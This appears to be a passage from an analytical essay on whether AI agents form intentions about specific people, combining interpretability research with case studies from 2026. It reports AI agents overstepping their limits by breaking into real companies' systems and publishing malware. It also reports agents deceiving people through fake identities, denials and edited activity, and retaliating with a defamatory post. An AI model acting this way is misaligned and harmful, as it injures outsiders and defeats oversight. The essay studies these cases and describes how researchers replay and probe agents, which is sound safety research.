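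The clearest results came from the model Qwen2.5-7B. When Yona and colleagues multiplied the activity of its Barack Obama neuron by minus three, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Suppressing an entity's own neuron had a similarly specific effect for 131 of the 200 entities. They then replaced the names in questions with X, asking, for example, who the spouse of X is, and activated the matching neuron at the X. A correct answer was among the model's five most likely next words for 63.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron.

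The model could already answer these questions when it saw the name, and Yona and colleagues tuned the activation strength separately for each entity, which may have made the result look stronger than it is. The effects were also weaker in other models. Still, this goes well beyond reading information out of a model, because the same neuron could both block and restore the model's knowledge of one entity. We can't infer much about Ana from this, though, because a model that never read about her in training can't have a neuron for her. An agent has to build whatever represents her from its context window.

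### Eleven channels that followed the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is the earliest detailed work on goals inside a trained network. It studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a piece of cheese in a simple maze. During training, the cheese was always in a small area at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. Predictions of where it would go based on three measurements, including the distance from a fork in the path to the cheese, were correct 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

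About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid that corresponds roughly to the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids and found eleven channels whose activity moved with the cheese. They then replaced the activity in those channels with activity from other mazes. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affected behaviour mostly by indicating where the cheese was, though they also carried other information.

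Mini and colleagues also set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value at a place where there was no cheese, and the network often went there. This worked less well for places far from the path to the top right. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

This is good evidence that the network used an internal state that represented the location of the cheese. But the state did not represent a particular piece of cheese, since all eleven channels would have stayed the same if someone had swapped the cheese for an identical piece in the same square. Similarly, the agent in the newsletter case could have an internal state that represents where to find the editor, and researchers could redirect the agent by editing that state, even if nothing in the model represented Ana.

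### An agent on a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* applied similar methods to OpenAI's open language model GPT-OSS-20B. The agent saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time until it reached a goal square. The grids were 7 to 15 squares on each side and ranged from empty to maze-like. The agent made more mistakes on bigger grids and grids with more walls, as one would expect if it was trying to reach the goal and sometimes found it hard.

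The researchers also added keys. When a door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and got through. With no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. Given two equally short routes, it took the one with the useless key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suspect the model had learned from other texts that keys mean progress in games. Someone who saw only these runs might think the agent wanted keys.

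A probe reconstructed the grid's contents from the model's activity with about 70% accuracy. It placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but often missed walls. The researchers used these reconstructions to test whether the agent's mistakes were consistent with how the model represented the grid. On average, 57.9% of its wrong moves would have been right if the grid had been as the probe reconstructed it.

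That would explain many failures as mistakes about the grid rather than the lack of a goal. But a slightly wrong map will make some wrong moves look right by chance, and overall the agent's moves fitted the true grid better than the reconstructed one. The researchers attribute the poorer fit to forcing the probe to pick a single square each for the agent and the goal, when the model's own information was less precise. The fit improved when they allowed several candidate squares.

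The interventions were less successful. The researchers copied in activity from grids where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Replacing the activity in one layer at a time, at the points where their probes read the map, did not change the agent's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the description is close to showing the model another grid, so it reveals little about how the model uses its map. The researchers therefore found a rough map that a probe could read, but did not establish that it guided the agent.

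### Knowing what someone wants

In the preprint *They Infer What You Meant*, independent researcher Kwon (2026) found a gap between having information and acting on it in a more everyday setting. A user tells a model either that he is proud of something he has made, such as a birdhouse, or that he wants blunt criticism of it, and then shows it to the model. The message ends with the same words in both cases, so a probe that reads the model's activity at the end has to rely on what the model has carried forward from the beginning.

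In six models, the probe identified which response the user wanted with perfect accuracy, even when the user's phrasing was of a kind absent from the probe's training data. A classifier that only counted words did no better than chance. Three of the six models nevertheless tended to offer unwanted advice to users who only wanted recognition. One of them, Qwen-3B, gave the wanted kind of reply 65% of the time, which rose to 98% when Kwon pushed its activity in a direction associated with recognition.

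Kwon had to search for a suitable layer and calculate the direction differently, rather than simply use the direction where the probe did best. The experiment therefore shows that something closely related to the probed information can control the reply. At full strength, the push could also override an explicit request for criticism. The models were fairly small, and larger ones mostly gave the wanted reply without the push.

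Kwon's study concerns the sender's intention and does not directly address the model's, but it matters for interpreting probes of an agent's model. If an agent wrote to Ana and a probe found information in its model that she wanted to be left alone, this would not show that the agent deliberately ignored her wishes. The information might never have influenced the part of the process that chose the message. Zhao and colleagues' agents that could report a second record but acted as if there were only one may have had a similar problem.

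### Asking the model what it meant

Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether a model's answer about what it intended depends on its own earlier state. The researchers showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but wrote the reply themselves, using a random word such as "bread". When they then asked whether the model had meant to say that word, it usually answered that it had been an accident.

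The researchers then repeated the experiment, but inserted a representation of "bread" into the model's activity before the reply. The model now accepted the word as its own more often. Inserting the representation only after the reply had no similar effect. So the model's answer depended partly on its internal activity before the word appeared, not just on how unlikely "bread" seemed when it reread the conversation.

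The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but Anthropic describes such abilities as highly unreliable. In a related test, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named a planted concept on only about 20% of trials, even with the best settings.

The inserted state may not have been an intention. The researchers obtained it by asking the model to talk about bread and recording its activity just before it started to respond, so the state could represent a plan to say "bread" or merely the topic of bread. The same ambiguity would arise if an agent said it had meant to write to Ana. Its report might be based on a trace of its decision to write to her, or only on a trace of having had her in mind.

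### How far to trust written reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. A line such as "Ana is the weak point, so I will press her" may or may not reveal what the agent was aiming at, but the text does seem to affect what the agent does next. In the grid study, the model's next move was almost certain once it had finished reasoning. A probe predicted that move 66% of the time from the model's activity after the reasoning, and 42% of the time from its activity before. The decision seems to have become much more definite while the model was writing.

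The reasoning can influence an action without giving the real reasons for that action. In the "bread" experiment, the model often explained why the word had come to mind, although the researchers had planted it. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* warns that models' accounts of how they reach their answers are often misleading, citing Turpin and colleagues (2023). An agent could write that it is pressing Ana because she is the editor when the real cause is something else about her or something in the wording of its task.

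The explanation for "bread" came afterward, in reply to a question. A plan an agent writes before acting is better evidence, because the agent rereads it on each later turn. Researchers can also test such a plan by editing it. If they change "Ana" to "Ben" in the plan and let the agent continue, its next email will show whether the name in the plan controls whom it writes to. If they delete "because she is the editor" and the agent sends Ana the same message, it didn't need that reason, though it may have had others.

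Until someone has run such tests on a given agent, its written reasoning seems to be fairly good evidence of whom it is about to contact but much weaker evidence of why. The absence of a hostile plan from that reasoning is even weaker evidence that the agent has none, because a model need not write down everything that influences it.

### Does behaviour have to come first?

According to *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, researchers can't identify beliefs or intentions by looking inside a model unless they also study how it behaves in many realistic settings. It gives the example of believing something versus accepting it. A barrister may proceed in court as if her client were innocent without believing that he is. Both states guide what she says, so a probe for "treated as true" would respond to both. Telling them apart requires changing the evidence or the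 stakes and seeing what she does. An agent could likewise believe that Ana is still the editor or merely work on that assumption.

The paper makes a similar point about the rhyming experiment, where Williams took the activity of "habit" alongside "rabbit" as a sign of weak commitment. People committed to one plan often keep another in reserve, and the reserve plan can affect how they carry out the one they chose. An agent determined to persuade Ana might keep Ben in mind in case she refuses. The internal activity alone wouldn't show whether the agent was undecided between them or had a plan and a fallback.

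Neuroscience provides a precedent in research on fish that sense their surroundings through electric fields. Researchers long tested these fish with signals that covered the whole body. They did not realise that prey produces a signal over only a small part of the body until they watched the fish hunt. When they imitated that signal, they found a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed.

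Goldstein and Levinstein reply that researchers have perfect internal access to language models, which makes up for the limited evidence from behaviour. This isn't very convincing, because someone can have every number in a network without knowing what any of them stands for. A better reply is that an intervention is an experiment on behaviour. Researchers change one internal state, leave the text alone and record what the model does, and they can repeat this in many settings. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that function vectors, the states that Williams discussed, triggered their tasks even in ordinary prose unlike the lists of examples they came from. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) cites this robustness as a reason to think that such states play some of the action-guiding role of intentions.

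Behaviour can mislead, as the grid study points out. An agent may fail because a task is too hard for it, and one with bad aims may behave well when that serves those aims. While Ana is the editor, behaviour also can't distinguish an aim about her from an aim about whoever is the editor, though the two might already differ inside the model. The paper doesn't dismiss internal research, and it is right that behavioural tests are needed to show what role an internal state plays. Once that role is known, though, looking inside the model could answer a question that behaviour leaves open.

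### Two names for one woman, one name for two

Suppose the agent reads about the editor, Ana Ruiz, on the staff page and about "Marta Vidal", her pen name, in an old issue. If its model represents her as one individual, the same internal state should be active for both names once the agent learns that they belong to the same woman. Changing that state should change how the agent treats both names. If the newsletter's designer is also called Ana Ruiz, the model should have separate states for the two women, and swapping those states should make the agent send the designer an email meant for the editor.

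Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) tested parts of this in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*. They gave five models about 160,000 sentences mentioning people, places, teams and other entities, and measured how well the models' activity for each entity formed its own cluster, on a scale where 1 means perfect separation. When several entities shared a name, the models scored about 0.8 to 0.9. In one model, the country of Georgia and the American state of Georgia were mixed together at the bottom but clearly separate by the eighth layer. When one entity had several names, the scores were 0.66 to 0.8. Models did worst when the names looked very different, as with a Basque basketball team known as both Saski Baskonia and Taugrés.

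Sakata and colleagues made these comparisons after reducing the activity to twenty dimensions with a method that uses the correct labels to find where entities differ most. The result therefore shows that the information is present, as a good probe would. They also inserted the activity for an entity into a question that asked which of two candidates it was, and the model chose correctly about 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the candidates in their example, San Diego and San Francisco, have different names, so a model could choose correctly between them without being able to distinguish entities that share a name.

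The neurons that Yona and colleagues studied partly pass the test with two names. Most spellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, as did variants of "FBI" and the name of Paris in several languages. But the full list also assigns one neuron to both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and another to both Troy and Helen of Troy, so neither neuron singles out one thing. The names in each pair end with the same word, and the researchers recorded activity at the end of each name, so these neurons may respond partly to that word. The shared word can't fully explain the result, though, since Mexico and New Mexico got different neurons.

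Tests that only ask models questions show how much identifying a person depends on information beyond the name. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) included five pairs of different historical people with identical names. Given only the names, five models failed on every pair, as expected, since only dates, family ties and political circumstances could tell the people apart. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) has 601 pairs of names that belong to one person, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, and matches each pair with a different person who nearly always has the same occupation. Researchers could use these pairs to look for one internal state that corresponds to both of a person's names, but they would need other material to study different people who share a name.

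Nobody appears to have run both halves of the test, with interventions, on an agent that is trying to influence one of the people involved. Researchers could do this with an open model and the simulated newsletter. They would give the agent notes on both women named Ana Ruiz, let it start pressing the editor, and locate the activity inside the model that distinguishes her from the designer. They would then replace that activity with the activity for the designer and see which woman the agent emails next. If it switched to the designer while still writing "Ana Ruiz", the activity would have more influence than the name on whom the agent targets.

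The researchers would also have to give the editor's job to Ben. If the state that directs the emails then switches to representing him, it stood for whoever was editor. If it still represents Ana and directs emails to her, it is a better candidate for part of an intention about her. The researchers should repeat the test in a new session, because a model rebuilds its activity from the text each time. If the agent's saved notes no longer distinguish the two women, separate states in the old session won't help it find the right woman.

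## Incidents in which agents acted against a named person

Researchers could replace Ana in the simulated newsletter, but when an agent acts against a real person, investigators have only the posts, messages and logs that remain. Two incidents from 2026 have unusually detailed records. In February, an agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. In July, an agent in a British government test used false identities to press a programmer to accept its code.

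### A refusal and an attack

Scott Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a popular chart-drawing library for the Python programming language, and decide which proposed changes go into it. In February 2026 he rejected a change from an OpenClaw agent that called itself MJ Rathbun. The main source for what followed is Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a series of four blog posts.

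The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the agent had picked a task labelled "Good first issue". Matplotlib's maintainers reserve such tasks for beginners, and Shambaugh had spent longer writing this one up than it would have taken him to make the change himself. The project also requires every submission to involve a human who understands the code. Shambaugh closed the agent's request as a matter of routine.

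The agent then looked through his past code contributions and searched the web for personal information about him. It published a post of about 1,100 words with his name in the title and linked to it from the closed request. The post accused him of hypocrisy and prejudice, claimed that he felt threatened by AI, and presented invented details as facts. In a second post, the agent listed what it had learned, including that some people will block AI submissions whatever their quality and that it is right to fight back. It later apologised in the discussion of the request and on its blog, and kept submitting code to other projects.

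Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a reply. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. The maintainers later decided the change wasn't worth making, so they wouldn't have accepted it from a human either.

### What the operator had asked for

Six days after the attack, the person who ran the agent came forward anonymously. Shambaugh reproduces their explanation in his last post, along with the file that defined the agent's personality.

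The operator described the agent as a social experiment. Its job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and the operator had also told it to blog often about its work and document its dealings on GitHub, where matplotlib keeps its code. The operator's daily messages to it were a few words long. When the agent reported a comment on one of its requests, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, and claimed that when the agent reported people's objections, the only reply was "you should act more professional".

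The personality file called the agent a "scientific programming God". It included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down when right, but also a rule against being an "asshole". It didn't mention retaliation. OpenClaw lets an agent edit this file, and the operator didn't know when the line about not backing down was added, so either the agent or the operator may have written it.

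Much of this account rests on the word of the agent's operator, who remains anonymous. Shambaugh has logs of what the agent did on GitHub but not of its messages with the operator, and he points out that the operator could have made up the whole explanation, including the file. It is also unclear which model produced the attack, because the operator switched between several companies' models. Shambaugh's personal estimates are a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack on its own initiative, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent, only a human pretending to be one.

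Shambaugh had earlier plotted the agent's activity on GitHub. The agent worked for 59 hours straight and published the attack about eight hours in. This suggests that software was running the account, but a person could still have sent it instructions at any point. The speed of the posts is better evidence that a machine researched and wrote them, though it doesn't show whose idea they were. The agent attacked nobody else and apologised, which makes it less likely that the operator wanted to cause trouble. But the operator waited six days to come forward and had good reason to play down their own part. The agent commented that it received guidance about getting on with maintainers only after the attack. Shambaugh gives this comment little weight because the agent also claimed in it to have deployed itself.

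Shambaugh thinks the danger to other people is much the same whether the agent or its operator had the idea, but the difference matters more for the question of intention. If the operator named Shambaugh as the target, the agent could still have intended to attack him, just as an assistant can intend to write to Ana because his boss told him to. But the choice of Shambaugh would then be evidence of the operator's aims, not the agent's.

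### The man or the refusal

Suppose the agent did act on its own. Its attack clearly affected Shambaugh. There is also fairly good evidence that the agent represented him, because it collected information from several places, treated it all as about one man and used it to build a case against him. The invented details don't count against this, since on Kripke's and Recanati's theories a false statement can still be about the person the information came from. There is very little evidence of tracking, because his name, account and role never changed.

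The personal detail in the post is weak evidence of why the agent chose Shambaugh, the maintainer who had closed its request. If a colleague had closed it, the agent could have looked up that person's history in the same way and put their name in the title. The lessons Shambaugh quotes from the second post are about people who block AI submissions in general.

The operator's instructions explain part of what happened. An agent with orders to blog about its work and document its dealings on GitHub was likely to write about a refusal and name the person responsible. Those orders don't explain why it searched for personal information or speculated that he was insecure. The lines about strong opinions and not backing down come closer to explaining this, but they would apply equally to anyone who refused its code.

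The agent stopped attacking Shambaugh even though the request stayed closed and he remained a maintainer. An agent determined to harm him, or to get that one change accepted, would have had reason to continue. But people had criticised the post by then, and the operator may already have told the agent to act more professionally, so its stopping is weak evidence about its original aim.

Shambaugh has published the agent's GitHub activity, which should show whether other maintainers had refused its code before he did and how it responded. If several had refused and it attacked only him, something about him or his refusal must have prompted the attack, perhaps that he turned it down for being an AI agent. If he was the first, the agent may have been ready to attack anyone who refused its code.

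The simplest explanation of the current evidence is that the agent targeted the person who had rejected its code, and learned about him in order to do so. If it had intentions at all, it may well have had one about Shambaugh, but probably as a step in a broader effort against whoever blocked its code.

### A test that reached real people

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 it was running a challenge in which agents had to break into a simulated computer network and find a hidden piece of data. To see what the models could do, AISI gave them access to the open internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual traffic and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

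According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which accounted for 43 of the runs, took 17 of these actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The 19 actions aren't independent pieces of evidence, since most came from one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

That agent searched GitHub for words connected with the challenge and found an unrelated open-source project. Willison reproduces a 34.5-hour timeline from AISI's technical paper that summarizes what the agent did next. The agent proposed a change that contained malicious code and emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented names. When a member of the public warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it, then used a second account, posing as an independent reviewer, to back up the denial. AISI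 adds that the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. A maintainer rejected the change, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI says the agent did this to try to solve the challenge. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led agents to believe they couldn't solve it within the rules, though some acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or specifically told them not to.

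One agent also left public messages for others working on the same challenge, explaining how to reuse accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. This makes it harder to say who would have an intention about the maintainer. If a later agent had used one of those accounts to write to him, it would have been continuing an effort it hadn't begun.

### Taking a person for a character

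AISI wrote in its technical paper that it was "uncertain to what extent the model recognised it was taking actions against real people". The agent had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

An agent could have had an intention about the maintainer even if it took him for a fictional character. Suppose a man at an interactive play goes through the wrong door, finds an office worker at her desk and interrogates her as a murder suspect, thinking she is an actor. He intends to get a confession out of her, although he doesn't intend to frighten a stranger. Similarly, if Mythos 5 had intentions, it could have intended to get this maintainer to accept the code without intending to deceive a real person. Its information came from his project and his account, so if it took him for a fictional character, it would have been mistaken about him.

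Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, tested whether this mistake explained the attack. They edited the compacted summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the malicious change, replacing misleading words such as "personas" and adding as many as 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was outside the scope of the exercise, that the agent had found him through a coincidence of keywords, and that the attack would affect real people. Mythos 5 then continued from the edited summary, with a simulator in place of the internet.

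Once it had about four clarifications, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often than not, when the researchers asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules, but it still attacked. With all 16 clarifications, it went on attacking, or preparing to attack, in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section that forbade any attack, it continued in only 3 of 25. The prohibition had far more effect than all the facts about the maintainer, so a lack of information can't be the whole explanation, at least in these replays.

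Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer wasn't real. It pointed out that his project suited the theme of the exercise, although it had found the project by searching for that theme. It also argued that the exercise must be solvable and that no other way in was left, which assumes that attacking him was part of the exercise. Every reason the researchers classed as invalid favoured the conclusion that he was simulated. They suspect "motivated reasoning" that favours whatever lets the model finish its task. Anthropic's response to the incident, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, uses the same term. The maintainer was in fact simulated in the replays, but Mythos 5 raised the possibility of simulated tool results in only 9% of runs.

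Mythos 5's answers didn't match its actions. Like the barrister who proceeds as if her client were innocent, it may have worked on the assumption that the maintainer was simulated without consistently representing him that way. Often the issue didn't come up. In the replays where models attacked, they wrote about possible harm to real people in 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. In the rest, they seem to have represented the maintainer mainly as someone who could approve the code.

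### The maintainer or the task

Mythos 5's actions are better evidence of intention than MJ Rathbun's post, because the effort lasted longer and adapted to what happened. When one approach failed, the agent tried another, and when someone raised the alarm, it responded and adjusted its plans. A planning theorist would look for this kind of persistence. The agent also approached the maintainers both by email and on GitHub, so it had to connect a person's account with their email address, which an agent that only replies to the newest message in a thread never has to do. Its summary had separate entries for two maintainers, with facts about each, which is some evidence that it represented them as individuals.

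But the agent did all of this to get the change approved. It found the project through a keyword search, wrote to both maintainers, and showed no interest in either beyond what they could do for the task. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same strategy when they gave eight models 100 simulated challenges in varied settings. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, but it usually stated that its tool results were fake, which makes its figure hard to interpret. Four other models did so in 0.3% to 8% of runs, and two never did. When Mythos 5 held back, its written reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles. Apparently, a person only had to be useful and within reach to become its target.

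The maintainer had not approved the change when AISI ended the July runs, so nobody saw what the agent would have done once he no longer mattered to its task. One of the 16 clarifications in the replays comes close to testing this. The agent was told that getting code into the project would bring it no nearer to the hidden data, so the maintainer's approval would not help it. Mythos 5 kept attacking, but it doesn't seem to have accepted the clarification. As the attack went on, it said more and more often, when asked, that attacking would help with the task. So it probably still had an ordinary reason to press him, and the continued attack doesn't show that it had become fixated on him.

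### The limits of case reports

Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, apply theories from criminology to 18 incidents, including AISI's, the attack on the AI company Hugging Face and Anthropic's test incidents. They separate evidence that an agent acted from evidence of why it acted. They claim only that their explanations are plausible, because the record contains only what someone noticed and chose to disclose. They call the agents "deviant" rather than "criminal" because, they say, criminal vocabulary implies an intent that these systems lack. They therefore assume an answer to whether agents have intentions, but separating the two kinds of evidence is useful whatever the answer is.

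Public reporting probably also favours cases that involve a particular person. An agent that names a maintainer in a headline is more likely to make the news than one that complains about "the maintainers" of a project. The known incidents may therefore make agents look more interested in individuals than they usually are.

These two cases also don't show how common such behaviour is. By Shambaugh's account, OpenClaw was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, and nobody knows how many agents have had their code refused and moved on. AISI knows how many runs it carried out, but it used a hard task, with open internet access and without the usual filters. It says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other conditions.

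The public has neither MJ Rathbun's reasoning nor the operator's messages, which would be needed to find out who chose the target. AISI has full transcripts, including the model's reasoning, and is sharing them with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The public can see only excerpts with the identifying details removed. Even when written reasoning is available, it is better evidence of what an agent will do than of why.

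Nobody can reliably rerun the MJ Rathbun case, because the agent's files may have changed and its model is uncertain. AISI can restart Mythos 5 repeatedly from the summary of its work. AISI's researchers have changed the summary's information about the maintainer, but they have not yet changed who the maintainer was. If they wrote in the summary that he had handed the project to a colleague, they could see whether Mythos 5 started writing to the colleague or kept writing to the original maintainer.

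## Incidents in which agents attacked the wrong target

In AISI's test, Mythos 5 itself picked out the maintainer, who was never part of the exercise. When an agent attacks something other than its assigned target, investigators can also ask what it mistook that thing for. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July 2026 and a fourth in September.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which Anthropic began after OpenAI reported that its own models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face. The three incidents involved six runs. In each run, the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without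 internet access, but they weren't told which systems were off limits. Because of a configuration error, they could reach the internet.

An agent in such an exercise might be targeting a particular company, whichever company has the name given in the scenario, or whichever machine holds the flag. As long as everything stays inside the exercise, it will behave much the same in all three cases.

### A company with nearly the same name

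In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it attacked the right machine for about 1,800 actions without finding the name. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found a real company with a nearly identical name. It broke in, downloaded users' details, deleted an account, and stopped only when it lost access. Opus 4.7 broke into the same company in three other runs.

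In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but it didn't stop. In two of them, it concluded that the organisers must have included the real company in the exercise.

This is a case of mistaken identity, as when Rose shot Harnisch because he took him for Schliebe. Opus 4.7 was reading the real company's data and using what it found to choose its next steps. If it had intentions at all, at least one was about that company, and it falsely believed that the company was part of the exercise. Its mistake was the reverse of Louis's, who took one man for two, because it took two companies for one, or at least treated an attack on the real company as part of its assignment against the other.

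Anthropic paused the run at various points and asked Opus 4.7 questions. It said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. It thought the most likely explanation was that a real company had made an arrangement with the organisers. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, and whether that permission covered a real company's systems, Opus 4.7 always conceded that it didn't have permission.

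Anthropic also edited the record of the run and let Opus 4.7 continue from there. With the record unedited, the model accessed the real company's system in about 69% of reruns. Evidence that the company had been in business for years made almost no difference. A notice on the system forbidding access reduced the figure to about 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read pages or data. A note from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero.

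These results suggest that Opus 4.7 had no interest in this company for its own sake, because its attack depended on believing the company was part of the exercise. It's harder to tell whether the model was looking for the name or the flag. The name explains why four runs ended up at the same company, and it was one of the model's reasons for thinking the company was a legitimate target. But Opus 4.7 searched for the name only after failing to find the flag on the assigned machine, and after breaking in, it looked for the flag among the company's users. So the name was probably just a clue to where the flag might be. Researchers could check this by telling the model, partway through the attack, that the flag was on a machine belonging to a company with a different name.

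### Software for a company that didn't exist

Claude Mythos 5's task was to attack another fictional company. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software, because it expected the company to install the package. It spent most of the run trying to get an account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that automatically check new software.

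The company in Mythos 5's plan did not exist, just as there is no Ana Ruiz if the name is only a pen name. On the orthodox account, Mythos 5 had at most a plan about whatever company fitted the scenario, and no company did. However, the flag it was trying to get by attacking the company did exist, as data on a test machine.

Mythos 5 didn't choose the 15 systems or know about them when it published the software. They were like strangers who drink poison left out for an imaginary enemy. According to Anthropic's July report, the model didn't directly target the security firm that suffered most, since it didn't know at that point that the firm existed. But the firm's scanner then leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the firm's database, so it was now using information from a particular firm to attack that firm. It took the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise, which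 makes this later step another case of mistaken identity.

How we should describe Mythos 5's intentions also depends on whether it really believed that the internet was simulated. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the software on the real registry would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself that the registry was simulated. Anthropic later showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly written that the results were real for only 1% of its actions.

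Mythos 5's answers also changed during the run. When Anthropic paused the run and asked soon after the model had committed to the plan, it acknowledged a possible effect on the real world up to 88% of the time. By the time it published the software, it almost never did. When Anthropic added evidence that the registry was real, the model became much more likely to say that it might be, but went ahead about as often as before. Only telling it outright that the site was on the public internet always stopped it from publishing there, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to publish.

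Mythos 5 may have acted this way because it wanted to avoid harming real people but believed there were none, or because it didn't care much whether they were real. The reruns fit the second explanation better, although the effect of the flat statement shows that the model wasn't completely indifferent. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. For 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated in its written reasoning, the tools' output indicated that it was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because such tools can invent things.

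If Mythos 5 did suspect that the registry was real, it could have foreseen that strangers might install the software. But as with the passengers on the bombed plane, any oblique intention would concern whoever installed it, not any of the 15 systems in particular.

### A research model that stopped

Anthropic's most encouraging case in July involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Partway through the model's exercise, the machine it was attacking shut down because each machine in the exercise ran for only 24 hours.

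The shutdown was in effect an accidental swap test, because it removed the target while the agent was still working. The research model searched for the missing machine and eventually scanned about 9,000 possible targets. It decided that some machines near its old target belonged to other competitors in the exercise, suspected that one of them might hold the flag, and broke into one. This suggests it was after whatever held the flag rather than the machine it had started with.

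The machine the research model broke into belonged to a real company. The model later recognised the company's name, decided the company was outside the exercise and stopped. A planning theorist would expect this of an agent that learns its plan rests on a false belief.

The outcome was lucky, because when Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had recognised the company, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, the model never stopped. When Anthropic wrote into the model's reasoning that it was dealing with a real company, it always stopped. Apparently the model would stop if it believed the company was real, but usually failed to reach that conclusion. This isn't certain, because an inserted sentence may work more like an instruction than a belief.

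In another experiment, Anthropic replayed an earlier part of the run, in which the model was trying to work out whether the internet was real, but this time all the evidence clearly showed that it was. The model never attacked the real systems, but it always started looking for other, simulated targets. Its intention therefore seems to have been de dicto, directed at whatever machine in the exercise held the flag rather than at any particular machine.

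### An agent that tried to give up

The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic's July review missed it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but another configuration error stopped the command from working. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it found a machine belonging to an outside organisation, broke in, changed settings and read one person's personal information.

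The model described its target as part of the exercise in 87% of its passages of reasoning, and considered that the target might be an unrelated organisation in only 1%. It had read about a particular person, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it was looking for them. It also repeatedly tried to stop, which suggests that it wasn't firmly committed to attacking anyone. It seems to have kept looking for the flag because it couldn't end the task.

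### What Anthropic concluded

Anthropic said in July that it had seen no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make models behave as they should. It thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation.

In September Anthropic partly changed its mind, saying it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which a model keeps working on its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still finds no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task.

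Anthropic revised its account of the models' beliefs but not of their goals. Its account of their goals fits the evidence that the models were trying to get the flag. But even if the models had only the goal they were assigned, they could still have had intentions about the companies they attacked.

One of Anthropic's experiments raises doubts about how settled any such intention was. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came right before its next action, but 40% of the time if it had taken three turns since the reminder. Intentions as Bratman describes them also resist reconsideration, but a rule that forbids a plan should still count three turns later. Mythos 5 may have carried on partly because its context window was full of its own recent attempts, and not because it had settled on a target.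 Anthropic saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research model incidents.

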